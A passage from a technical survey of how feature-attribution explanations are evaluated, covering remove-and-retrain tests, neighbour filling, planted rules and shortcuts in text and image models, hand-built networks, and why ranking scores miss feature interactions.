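Replacing pixels in images raises similar problems. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, point out that replacing a pixel with the average colour hardly changes it if it was already close to average, and that a large patch of average colour still reveals the shape of what it covers. Random noise destroys more of the content but adds sharp artefacts that photographs don't contain. Blurring adds fewer artefacts but may leave the content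 recognisable. They also cite Tomsett and colleagues (2020), who found that switching between zeros and random noise greatly affected the scores.

### Lost information or a strange input

A drop after removing a feature may occur because the replacement destroyed information the model needs, or because it created an input so unlike the training data that the model's output is unreliable. Shuffling a table can cause the second problem by creating impossible combinations of feature values.

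Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) They used ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour reduced accuracy from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore contained most of the useful information, and the lost information explains at most 13 of the 76 percentage points by which the first network's accuracy fell.

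The same mismatch occurs in language models. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, note that even models trained with mask tokens are usually trained with only 12 or 15 per cent of the words masked, while removal tests mask up to 100 per cent. Later training for a specific task may also erase what a model learned about the mask token.

### Remove and retrain

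Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR) to separate the two causes:

1. Train a model and compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10 per cent of pixels with the average colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent replaced.
3. Train a new model from scratch on each altered training set. Repeat this five times, because training results vary.
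4. Measure the new models' accuracy on the altered test images. A good explanation should lower it more than a random ranking does.

They tested 18 explanation methods and control rankings on three image collections. They also ran the reverse experiment, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. Altogether this required 540 altered datasets and 2,700 trained networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the rankings when only a tenth of the pixels remain. Birdsnap is a collection of bird photographs.

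| Ranking | ImageNet, top 90% removed (lower is better) | ImageNet, top 10% kept (higher is better) | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64 | 64 | 38 | 37 |
| Edge detector | 66 | 66 | 44 | 45 |
| Gradient | 67 | 68 | 56 | 58 |
| Integrated gradients | 68 | 70 | 60 | 63 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11 | 63 | 12 | 55 |

The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Integrated gradients adds up these responses along a path from a reference image, here a black one, to the actual image. SmoothGrad-Squared adds noise to the image 15 times and averages the squared gradients.

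When Hooker and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels and retrained the model, the gradient and integrated gradients did worse than choosing pixels at random on every dataset. They also did about as badly as, or worse than, an edge detector that ignores the model. SmoothGrad-Squared and a similar method, VarGrad, did far better. Without retraining, all the basic methods had seemed to work, because accuracy fell quickly no matter which pixels were removed.

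### Three objections to retraining

Retraining produces a different network from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues accept this, but argue that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because a retrained network can rely on other parts of the image. In their view, ROAR measures which features are informative in the data rather than which ones a given model uses.

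Hooker and colleagues supported ROAR with an artificial dataset of 16 features, of which only four contain the signal. They tested a deliberately wrong ranking that put the other 12 first. As these 12 were removed, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining but did not change with retraining, which they count as a success for ROAR. However, all 16 features also share a noise term about ten times as large as the signal, and a linear model can use the 12 features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. If the original model did this, it depended on the 12 features, as the model in the blood pressure example depends on age. In that case, the fall in accuracy without retraining correctly reflected the model's dependence on them, and ROAR's result was correct only about the data.

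Redundant features cause a second difficulty. As in the duplicate example, a model retrained without x1 can use x2 instead, so an explanation that correctly names x1 looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues note that a random ranking can seem to beat the best one for a simple tree that computes A OR D and ignores some of its inputs. Recomputing the explanation after each round of retraining fixes this, because the next round then removes the substitute as well. Hooker and colleagues found this infeasible at their scale and considered it unnecessary for deep networks. Madsen and colleagues recompute at every step, because otherwise redundancy distorts the result.

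The third problem is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the answer. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe a model that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a grey patch on that side. A model retrained on these altered pictures can infer the answer from the patch's position, so its accuracy stays high and the explanation gets a bad score. To see how much this matters, they trained a network only on black-and-white maps showing which pixels had been removed from the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network that saw the full photographs.

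### Filling in pixels from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues propose remove and debias (ROAD), which makes the removed area hard to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the diagonal ones. If some neighbours are also missing, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that the filled-in pixels don't exactly match the weighted average, which a network could use to recognise them.

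They ranked eight explanation methods on CIFAR-10 in several ways and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| Rankings compared | Filled with average colour | Filled from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the most or the least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
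| With or without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining now made little difference, they dropped it, which cut the time for testing one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. The replacement also changed which method ranked first. When they removed the most important pixels first and retrained, a smoothed version of integrated gradients came last of four related methods with average colour but first with neighbour filling.

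Higher agreement doesn't prove that the new ranking is correct, because two tests can share a bias. Neighbour filling also restores much of a pixel's content wherever the image is smooth, so the test measures roughly what the pixels add to their surroundings, much like conditional importance. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that neighbour filling works only for images. Adjacent columns in a table don't predict a missing value the way adjacent pixels do.

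Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that ROAR and ROAD share. They removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. After retraining, accuracy was 71 per cent with scattered pixels and 28 per cent with the rectangle, although the model played no part in choosing which pixels to remove. Scattered gaps leave enough detail nearby to recognise the bird, while a rectangle can hide it.

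Blurring alone can therefore improve an explanation's score. It can't add information about the model, yet when Song and colleagues blurred the attribution maps of several methods, the score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and in 78 of 81 under ROAD. This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why these two methods did so well, but they had noticed that the two removed whole objects while the others removed more scattered pixels.

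### Preparing the model for missing features

Another approach is to accustom the model to missing features before the test. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) briefly trains the existing model on inputs with random features removed, up to a fixed share β of all features. Because the removals don't depend on any explanation, the model can't learn to infer the answer from their shape, and the same retrained model can be used to test every explanation method. The test then removes a random part of the features an explanation names, but never more than β of all features. For example, if β is 0.1 and an explanation names 400 of an image's 1,000 pixels, a test set to remove half of the named pixels removes 100 instead of 200.

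To check the test itself, they replaced more and more of an explanation with noise to make a series of versions with a known order of quality. They then measured how well each test recovered this order when it removed important pixels. In the table, 1 is the correct order and −1 is the exact reverse. Grad-CAM is a method that highlights broad regions, and "partial removal" is Zheng's procedure without the extra training or the limit β.

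| Images and explanation | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.20 in reverse (−0.20) | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1 | 1 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR almost always gave noisier explanations better scores. F-Fidelity did best there, but in the other three rows partial removal was already perfect, so the extra training didn't improve the result. On short film reviews, even ordinary removal recovered the right order. The experiment also assumes that the original explanation was good, and it compares versions of one explanation, which is easier than comparing different methods.

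F-Fidelity still tests a slightly altered model. Madsen and colleagues avoid this by masking words while training the model that people will use. They leave half of the training examples intact and mask a random share of the words, from 0 to 100 per cent, in each of the others. They then use a statistical test to check whether masked inputs are in-distribution for the model. This approach doesn't help anyone who has to test a model that is already in use.

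### Negative attributions and the choice of reference

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues offered a different reason why popular methods do poorly under ROAR. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so those with strongly negative attributions stay in the image longest, and these can be part of the object. Suppose a network gives "cat" and "dog" equal scores, and so a probability of 0.5 each, and a patch of fur then adds 1 to the cat score and 2 to the dog score. The probability of "cat" falls to 1/(1 + e), or 0.27, so the patch gets a negative attribution for "cat" even if the animal is a cat. After ROAR has removed everything else, the retrained network can learn to recognise cats from such patches.

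Cai and colleagues propose ranking pixels by the size of their attributions regardless of sign, or keeping the top pixels instead of removing them. In their experiments on three image collections, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random under ROAR. When they kept the top pixels, integrated gradients consistently came first.

The results of Hooker and colleagues support the same conclusion. On ImageNet, a model reaches 70 per cent accuracy using only the tenth of pixels that integrated gradients ranks highest, and 68 per cent using only the tenth it ranks lowest. Both results are better than with a random tenth, so informative pixels seem to lie at both ends of the ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared, which has no negative values, easily outperforms the other methods when the top pixels are removed, but on ImageNet it does no better than random when only those pixels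 are kept. Hooker and colleagues put less weight on the experiments that keep pixels because the methods' scores were close together.

Cai and colleagues also recommend retraining only the network's final layer, which keeps the rest of the original model and can be about 100 times faster. They justify their new tests partly by the fact that integrated gradients comes first, as they expected from theory. But that method measures importance relative to a reference image, and their tests use the same reference as the replacement, so some of the agreement results from the tests' design. They defend this choice and criticise ROAD for replacing pixels with something other than the reference. They have a point when the aim is to check what one explanation claims, because an attribution relative to black is a claim about replacing pixels with black. But when the aim is to compare methods that use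 different references, any single replacement gives some of them an advantage.

When the explanation and the test use the same reference, both can also miss the same effect. On Swin-T, a transformer network, integrated gradients did hardly better than random. Cai and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with the function (x1 − x2)², which is the opposite of MATCH on binary inputs. The two features are equal everywhere on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the function stays at 0 and integrated gradients assigns 0 to both. Setting both features to 0 in a removal test doesn't change the output either.

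### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for studies that use attributions, and several of its items apply directly to removal tests. The experiments above suggest some more. For others to repeat a removal test, its report should state:

- the model and the exact output, such as a probability or the raw score before its conversion to a probability
- what counts as one feature, for example a pixel, a square of pixels, a word or part of a word
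- the replacement value, or the distribution of replacements with the number of draws and the random seed
- the order of removal, the shares removed, and whether the ranking takes account of signs
- any retraining, including which layers changed and which gaps the model saw
- the score of a random ranking, with gaps of a similar shape to those of the explanation
- the scores under at least one other replacement

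For the soup review, this could be: "We measure the change in the predicted probability of the positive class, without retraining the model. Replacing 'not' with 1,000 draws (seed 7) from the words that appear between 'was' and 'bad' in the training data lowers the probability by 0.57. Deleting 'not' lowers it by 0.70. Replacing one of the other words, chosen at random, lowers it by 0.04 on average."

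## Planting a known rule and scoring the ranking

The main difficulty with removal tests is that the score may fall just because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. Planting a rule avoids this problem. Researchers add a simple rule to the training data, train a model, confirm that it follows the rule, and then explain its predictions on inputs like the training examples. Because they know which features the rule uses, they can check whether an explanation ranks those features first.

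Similar rules get into real data by accident. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that classifiers trained on film reviews learn to look for ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the text. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. A developer would want an explanation to expose it, but explanation methods can disagree completely. In one film review, one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, two others gave it the lowest, and a fourth gave it a middling score. A developer couldn't tell from these scores whether the classifier relied on names.

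### Three rules and two checks

Bastings and colleagues planted rules in three collections of texts, with each text labelled 0 or 1. The collections were single sentences from film reviews (SST2), whole film reviews about ten times as long (IMDb), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The rules use invented tokens that do not appear in the original texts, written here as #0, #1 and #c. The table shows each rule applied to "the plot drags", a negative sentence originally labelled 0.

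| Rule | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Single token: #0 means 0 and #1 means 1 | the plot #1 drags | 1 |
| Token in context: the same, but only if #c is also present | #c the plot #1 drags | 1 |
| | the plot #1 drags | 0 (original label) |
| Ordered pair: the first of the two tokens decides | the #0 plot #1 drags | 0 |
| | the #1 plot #0 drags | 1 |

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick texts at random from the real dataset, insert the tokens at random positions, and set the label by the rule, whatever it was before. Add enough of these texts to make the dataset 20 per cent larger.
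2. For the two-token rules, also insert one of the tokens alone into some of the original texts without changing the label, so that neither token predicts the label by itself.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and a second model of the same design on the original data.
4. Test both models on new texts that all contain the planted rule.
5. Explain the first model's predictions on these texts, rank the tokens, and compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

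Step 4 contains two checks. The model trained on the mixed data should be right almost every time, which would show that it has learned the rule. The other model should be right half the time, which would show that the rest of the text doesn't reveal the label. Both checks succeeded. The first kind of model got at least 99.7 per cent right on every dataset, and the second kind got 50 per cent. Learning the rule lowered the models' accuracy on the unmodified texts by at most 0.6 percentage points, on average over the three rules, so they could still do their original task.

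For the two-token rules, however, the checks can't show that the model uses both tokens. Every test text for the token-in-context rule contains #c, so a model that read only #0 or #1 would also be right every time. The same is true of an ordered-pair model that reads only the first marker. Step 2 discourages this during training, but neither check measures whether it worked. A faithful explanation of a model that ignored #c would leave #c out and lose points for it. Testing the model on texts that contain only one of the two tokens would show whether it uses both.

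### Precision at k and mean rank

Bastings and colleagues score a ranking in two ways. Let k be the number of planted tokens in a text. Then

precision at k = (planted tokens among the k highest-ranked tokens) / k

averaged over all texts. The mean rank is the average, again over all texts, of the smallest r for which the r highest-ranked tokens include every planted one.

Take the ten-token text "The plot was thin but #0 the cast #1 shone", in which the ordered pair is planted and k is 2. Four possible rankings get these scores:

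| Ranking | Precision at 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| #0, #1, thin, shone, … | 1 | 2 |
| #0, thin, #1, shone, … | 0.5 | 3 |
| #0 first, #1 ninth | 0.5 | 9 |
| thin, shone, #1, #0, … | 0 | 4 |

If these rankings came from four different texts of this kind, the precision would be 0.5 and the mean rank 4.5. The second and third rankings have the same precision, but a reader going down the list would find the second token after three words in one and nine in the other. The fourth ranking has the worst precision, but a reader would still find both tokens sooner with it than with the third.

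The best possible rank is k, so a perfect ranking of two planted tokens scores 2. A random order of the ten tokens would have an average precision of 0.2 and an average rank of 7.3. Random ranks grow with the length of the text, so mean ranks from different datasets are not comparable. For the ordered pair, Bastings and colleagues measured random ranks of about 17 on SST2 and 162 on IMDb. Neither score depends on the sizes of the attributions or on how the planted tokens interact.

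The paper's formula for mean rank has two sets swapped. As written, it gives the r that minimises the number of top-r tokens that are not planted, but that number is already 0 when r is 0. The search should instead bring the number of planted tokens missing from the top r down to 0. This reading matches the paper's written description and its results, where rankings with a precision of 1 on two tokens have a mean rank of 2.

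### Results for two older kinds of classifier

The experiments used an LSTM, a network that processes text word by word, and BERT, a transformer with 109 million parameters. Both are far behind current language models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They still show how much can depend on the details of a method.

Each token enters these networks as a vector of several hundred numbers, so its gradient is also a vector, which a method has to reduce to one score. The L2 norm is the gradient vector's length. Gradient times input multiplies each component of the gradient by the matching component of the token's vector and adds up the products. The table gives the lowest and highest precision over the three datasets. For integrated gradients and LIME, it shows results from settings that worked comparatively well.

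| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.70–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

Gradient times input found every planted token in the LSTM when the rule used a single token, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token-in-context rule on IMDb, with a mean rank of 212, worse than the 161 of a random ranking. This is probably because the method can give negative scores. The ranking runs from the most positive score to the most negative, so a planted token with a strongly negative score ends up near the bottom. This weakness would not have shown up in a test with single tokens alone.

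For BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient was the best method by a wide margin. Its precision was 0.99 or more on seven of the nine combinations of dataset and rule, and 0.87 and 0.96 on the other two, both with long IMDb reviews. Other researchers had dismissed this method because its scores are never negative. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking the norm reduced precision to between 0.34 and 0.46, presumably because positive and negative components cancel out. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which used the average, found single planted tokens in SST2 only 12 to 13 per cent of the time.

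The scores also depended on the replacement values. Integrated gradients needs a reference vector for each token, and changing it from zeros to BERT's mask token raised the precision for single tokens on IMDb from 0.59 to 0.99. But LIME usually did better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than with the mask token. BERT's final training had included the unknown-word token but not the mask token.

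Methods with similar precision sometimes had different mean ranks. For the LSTM and the ordered pair in Wikipedia comments, the L2 norm had a precision of 0.56 and a mean rank of 13, while the average of the components had a precision of 0.60 and a mean rank of 21. A reader using the component average would therefore have to search much further down the ranking to find the second token. Each model was trained only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

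### Repetitions on newer language models

*XAI-Units* (2025) includes a version for models that write text. Its developers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, on two kinds of examples. The first paired ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers, which kept its normal behaviour intact. The second added a trigger word to the same requests and used a fixed response token as the answer. The developers also trained a model that responded to the trigger more reliably, but its general abilities noticeably declined, so strengthening the rule can make the model less realistic.

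*XAI-Units* divides the attribution of the trigger tokens by the sum of the other tokens' positive attributions, instead of using a rank. Suppose the trigger gets 0.6 and two other tokens get 0.5 and −0.5. The score is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. If the negative attribution counted, the other tokens would add up to 0 and the explanation would look perfectly focused on the trigger.

A rule can also be planted in a model's instructions, which requires no training. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, did this with decision models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing text. Some of the rules were OR rules, and Delaunay notes that removing one word at a time misses this kind of redundancy. A version of SHAP that scores pairs of words recovered 57.1 to 82.1 per cent of the OR pairs using probabilities,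 and 89.3 to 100 per cent using log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability already close to 1 can hardly rise when the second word is added, whereas log-odds have no upper limit.

*Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) reports weaker results for SHAP on GPT and Llama models with injected rules. It uses the reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant feature. When only the first position counted, SHAP scored 0.42 on each GPT model and 0.33 on each Llama model, so in most cases its top feature was not relevant to the rule. The reciprocal rank is lenient for a rule with several features, because ranking any one of them first gives a full score.

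Planted rules usually determine the label completely, which real shortcuts rarely do. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) therefore planted weaker rules in GPT-2, an early language model. They added one actor's name only to positive film reviews and another's only to negative ones, altering about 0.3 per cent of the training reviews. In tests, inserting the "bad" actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84 to 54 per cent. The model still used the rest of the review, so the name was not always the most important feature, and it would be unfair to require every ranking to put it first.

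Eshuijs and colleagues instead measured the probability that a method scores the planted name higher than a random name in the same review. LIME and their own new method, which traces the output of individual parts of the network back to words, both separated the names better than integrated gradients. The new method also left a wider gap between the two groups of scores and needed one run of the model instead of LIME's 3,000. But they had designed it after studying how this model processed these names, so it had an advantage over the others.

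### Rules made from ordinary words and pictures

Invented tokens make the rule unambiguous, but they also make the texts look artificial. In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) changed only the labels. They picked two ordinary words at random and gave every training text containing both words the label that was rarer among those texts. If the words were "cotton" and "candy" and the label was positive, a model trained on these data should rate "This cotton candy ruined my day" as positive.

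They did this with reviews of films, phones and books and with five kinds of classifier. If a trained model agreed with the rule on fewer than 90 per cent of the texts the rule covers, they started again with another pair of words. They then explained predictions for texts whose labels the rule had changed, and measured recall, the share of the planted words that appeared among the top b words, for b from 1 to 5. With two planted words, recall at b = 2 is the same as precision at 2. They also checked the actual weights of the logistic regressions and the splits of the decision trees, where the planted words always ranked first.

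The simplest explainer, a form of occlusion, did best on most of the complex models and beat LIME and SHAP in most cases. Sippy and colleagues found this surprising, because the rule is an interaction between two words and occlusion of this kind ignores interactions. But the rule is an AND, and every text they explained contains both words. Removing either word switches the rule off, so both get a large score. Under an OR rule, both scores would have been close to 0. The result therefore depends on the kind of rule as well as the quality of the explainers.

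Ordinary words also tend to occur together. If "cotton" appeared in exactly the same texts as "swab", a model could learn the rule from "swab", and an explainer that correctly named "swab" would lose points. Sippy and colleagues reply that this can happen to any explainer, and that repeating the test with different random words makes it very unlikely that one explainer is consistently disadvantaged. This justifies comparing explainers with each other, but not treating their scores as absolute measures of faithfulness.

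Zhou and colleagues found a way to force the model to use a planted feature. They first reassign the labels, keeping each with probability r and flipping it otherwise, and then add a mark to the input that depends on the new label. In a set of bird photographs, for example, every picture with the new label 1 might get a watermark. If r is 0.7, a model that uses only the bird has an expected accuracy of at most 70 per cent. If r is 0.5, the bird doesn't help predict the label, and any accuracy well above 50 per cent must come from the watermark. In their view, earlier datasets lacked this guarantee. One paired dogs and birds with different backgrounds, which was supposed to make the background decisive, but they found that a model could do well using the animal alone.

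Zhou and colleagues score image attributions by the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that falls inside the marked area. They count the area in both classes, because the absence of a watermark in the corner is as informative as its presence. With r = 0.5, the share should be close to 1. They trained 100 models on pairs of similar bird species, with watermarks, blurring and three other kinds of change, and analysed the 70 per cent of models that exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. SHAP did best, but on average it put only 69 per cent of its attribution into areas that covered 40 per cent of the picture, compared with 40 per cent for a uniform map. Saliency maps were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was missing.

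For text, they randomly relabelled beer reviews and replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. The classifier was more than 97 per cent accurate, so it clearly used the articles. Its attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text, are a popular form of explanation. The articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 8.6 per cent of the attention, barely more than they would get if attention were spread evenly. Zhou and colleagues recommend running this kind of test before any real analysis, by training a model that has to use a known feature and checking whether the chosen explanation method finds it.

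### A network with weights set by hand

A catalogue of explanation tests from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists dozens of studies that use artificial datasets. According to the catalogue, these studies assume that a model that predicts accurately uses the intended features. One partial safeguard in the catalogue is to score only explanations of correct and confident predictions.

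In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that the assumption can fail even for a perfect model. They trained a network on two pictures. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left, and the other had a disc in the centre and another at the lower right. The network classified both pictures correctly, even when shown only the objects at the edge, but it was right only half the time when shown just the central objects. It had learned to ignore the central objects, which were half of the features a designer would have counted as correct.

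The network was trained on only two pictures, and either object was enough to tell them apart, so it did not need to use both. The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not that it is common. Zhou's relabelling rules out the use of features outside the marked area, but a model might still use only one letter of a watermark. This has little effect on a score based on the share of attribution inside the area, because the letter is inside it. It affects scores that require an explanation to find every planted feature, such as precision at k, more.

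Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the network's weights themselves. Their main network has 17 layers and identifies the most common of several foreground colours in a picture. For each pixel and each target colour, three small detectors check the red, green and blue values, each returning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The network adds the three results, subtracts 2 and replaces negative numbers with 0, so the outcome is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel of a target colour therefore matters, and all pixels of the same colour matter equally.

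A method passes their test if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is at least 0.5. Integrated gradients passed when its reference image had the true background colour, a very dark grey with all three colour values at 20 out of 255. It failed with the usual black reference image, although the two colours are hard to tell apart by eye. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong.

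The same network can test the removal tests. Zhang and colleagues ranked the explanation methods by their agreement with the known pixels, ranked them again by three removal tests, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. They did this for two versions of the network, one that ignores unfamiliar colours and one that reacts to them erratically, as a trained network might:

| Removal test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts erratically |
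|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Strange inputs made all three tests less accurate and the insertion test useless. Even without them, insertion and deletion agreed only moderately with the truth. This supports planting a rule, although a network built by hand differs from a trained one. Zhang and colleagues accept that a method that passes their test may still fail on a trained model, though failing the test does show that the method can't be trusted on every model.

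### Agreement with a reference ranking

When there is no planted rule, researchers sometimes compare an explanation with the ranking from an established method. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, for language models that explain other models' predictions. They trained a logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to predict defaults on 39,239 loans from 24 features. For the reference rankings, they used each coefficient multiplied by the applicant's value for that feature in the regression, and SHAP for XGBoost.

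Geng and colleagues used two measures, top-k overlap and Kendall's tau. Top-k overlap is the number of features that the two top-k lists share, divided by k. It has the same form as precision at k, with the reference list in place of the planted features. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree on order. It is the number of pairs of features in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, the rankings A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D agree on five of six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Geng and colleagues computed tau only for features in both top-k lists. Two lists of five that share two features, in the same order, would therefore have the maximum tau of 1 but an overlap of 0.4.

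When the prompt contained the reference ranking, GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash copied it correctly in all but one of 3,000 answers. This tests copying, not explanation. In the harder task, the prompt contained only the applicant's data and the predicted probability of default, and the language model had to name the four most important features. In some runs it also saw two worked examples. The table gives the average overlap:

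| Language model | Regression, no examples | Regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Choosing four of the 24 features at random would give an average overlap of 4/24, or 0.17. Without examples, the best results were only slightly better than chance, and several were worse. The language models weren't given the coefficients or the trees, so their answers were guesses based on general knowledge about lending. Newer models have replaced all three, but they would lack the same information.

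Chance also matters when k is large. Asked for a complete ranking without examples, GPT-4-turbo had an overlap of 0.82 with the top 20 features of XGBoost, slightly below the 20/24, or 0.83, expected from a random ranking.

Redundant features can unfairly lower the overlap. In every loan Geng and colleagues print, the applicant's highest and lowest credit scores are 4 points apart, so the two columns contain practically the same information. When both are in the reference list, an answer that names only one of them loses a quarter of the top-4 overlap.

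Geng and colleagues stress that agreement with a reference does not guarantee faithfulness. For the regression, the reference is an exact breakdown of the model's score before it is converted to a probability. For XGBoost, the reference is SHAP, which is itself an explanation, so an answer that agreed with it would share its errors. Sippy and colleagues had raised the same objection to comparing explainers with each other, arguing that agreement gives no reason to trust either explanation unless the reference is known to be faithful.

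## Why a perfect ranking can miss an interaction

Precision at k and mean rank measure whether an explanation puts the right features at the top of its list, but not whether it shows how those features work together, since a ranking only gives their order. An explanation can therefore get the best possible score on a planted rule and still leave its reader unable to predict what the model will do when one feature changes.

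### The same score for four rules

Take an explanation that ranks x1 and x2 first and the eight irrelevant features after them. Its scores are perfect under the average, AND, OR and MATCH, but switching x1 from 0 to 1 has a different effect under each rule:

| Rule | Precision at 2 | Mean rank | Change in output when x2 = 0 | Change in output when x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
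| AND | 1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 2 | +1 | 0 |
| MATCH | 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose both features are 0 for an applicant and an output of 1 means approval. Under OR, changing either feature is enough, while AND requires changing both. Under MATCH, the output is already 1, and changing only one feature would lose the approval. The ranking is the same in all three cases, so the applicant can't use it to decide whether to change one feature, both, or neither.

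The scores are equal because both formulas compare only the features the rule uses with the features at the top of the ranking, and neither includes the rule's output. Two binary features have four possible combinations of values, so there are 16 rules that return 0 or 1 for each combination. Two of these rules are constant and four depend on a single feature, which leaves ten that depend on both. A precision of 1 is consistent with all ten. With three features, it is consistent with the 218 rules that depend on all three.

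### Half credit for half a pair

An explanation that finds only one of two planted features gets a precision of 0.5. This suggests that it has found half of the rule, but how much one feature reveals depends on the rule. One way to measure this is the share of the output's variance that x1 explains on its own:

| Rule | Precision at 2 if only x1 is found | Variance explained by x1 alone |
|---|---|---|
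| Average | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| AND | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| OR | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| MATCH | 0.5 | 0 |

Half credit is accurate for the average, generous for AND and OR, and undeserved for MATCH.

The ordered pair that Bastings and colleagues planted in texts resembles MATCH in that neither token predicts the label by itself. They chose such rules because real shortcuts can work this way. In a film review containing "3 out of 10", the "3" alone does not indicate a negative review, nor would the four tokens if they were scattered through the text or reordered. An explanation that highlights only the "3" gives a developer a place to start looking but does not reveal the shortcut.

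### What averaging hides

Averaging the scores over many texts loses more information. Here are three imaginary explanation methods, tested on texts of ten tokens with two planted tokens each:

| Positions of the planted tokens | Precision at 2 | Mean rank | Texts with both in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and tenth in every text | 0.5 | 10 | 0% |
| First and second in half of the texts, ninth and tenth in the rest | 0.5 | 6 | 50% |
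| First and sixth in every text | 0.5 | 6 | 0% |

Precision does not distinguish the three methods. Mean rank separates the first from the second, but the second and third are tied on both scores, even though the second reveals the whole pair in half of the texts and the third never does. The last column is the most informative for a rule in which neither token means anything alone.

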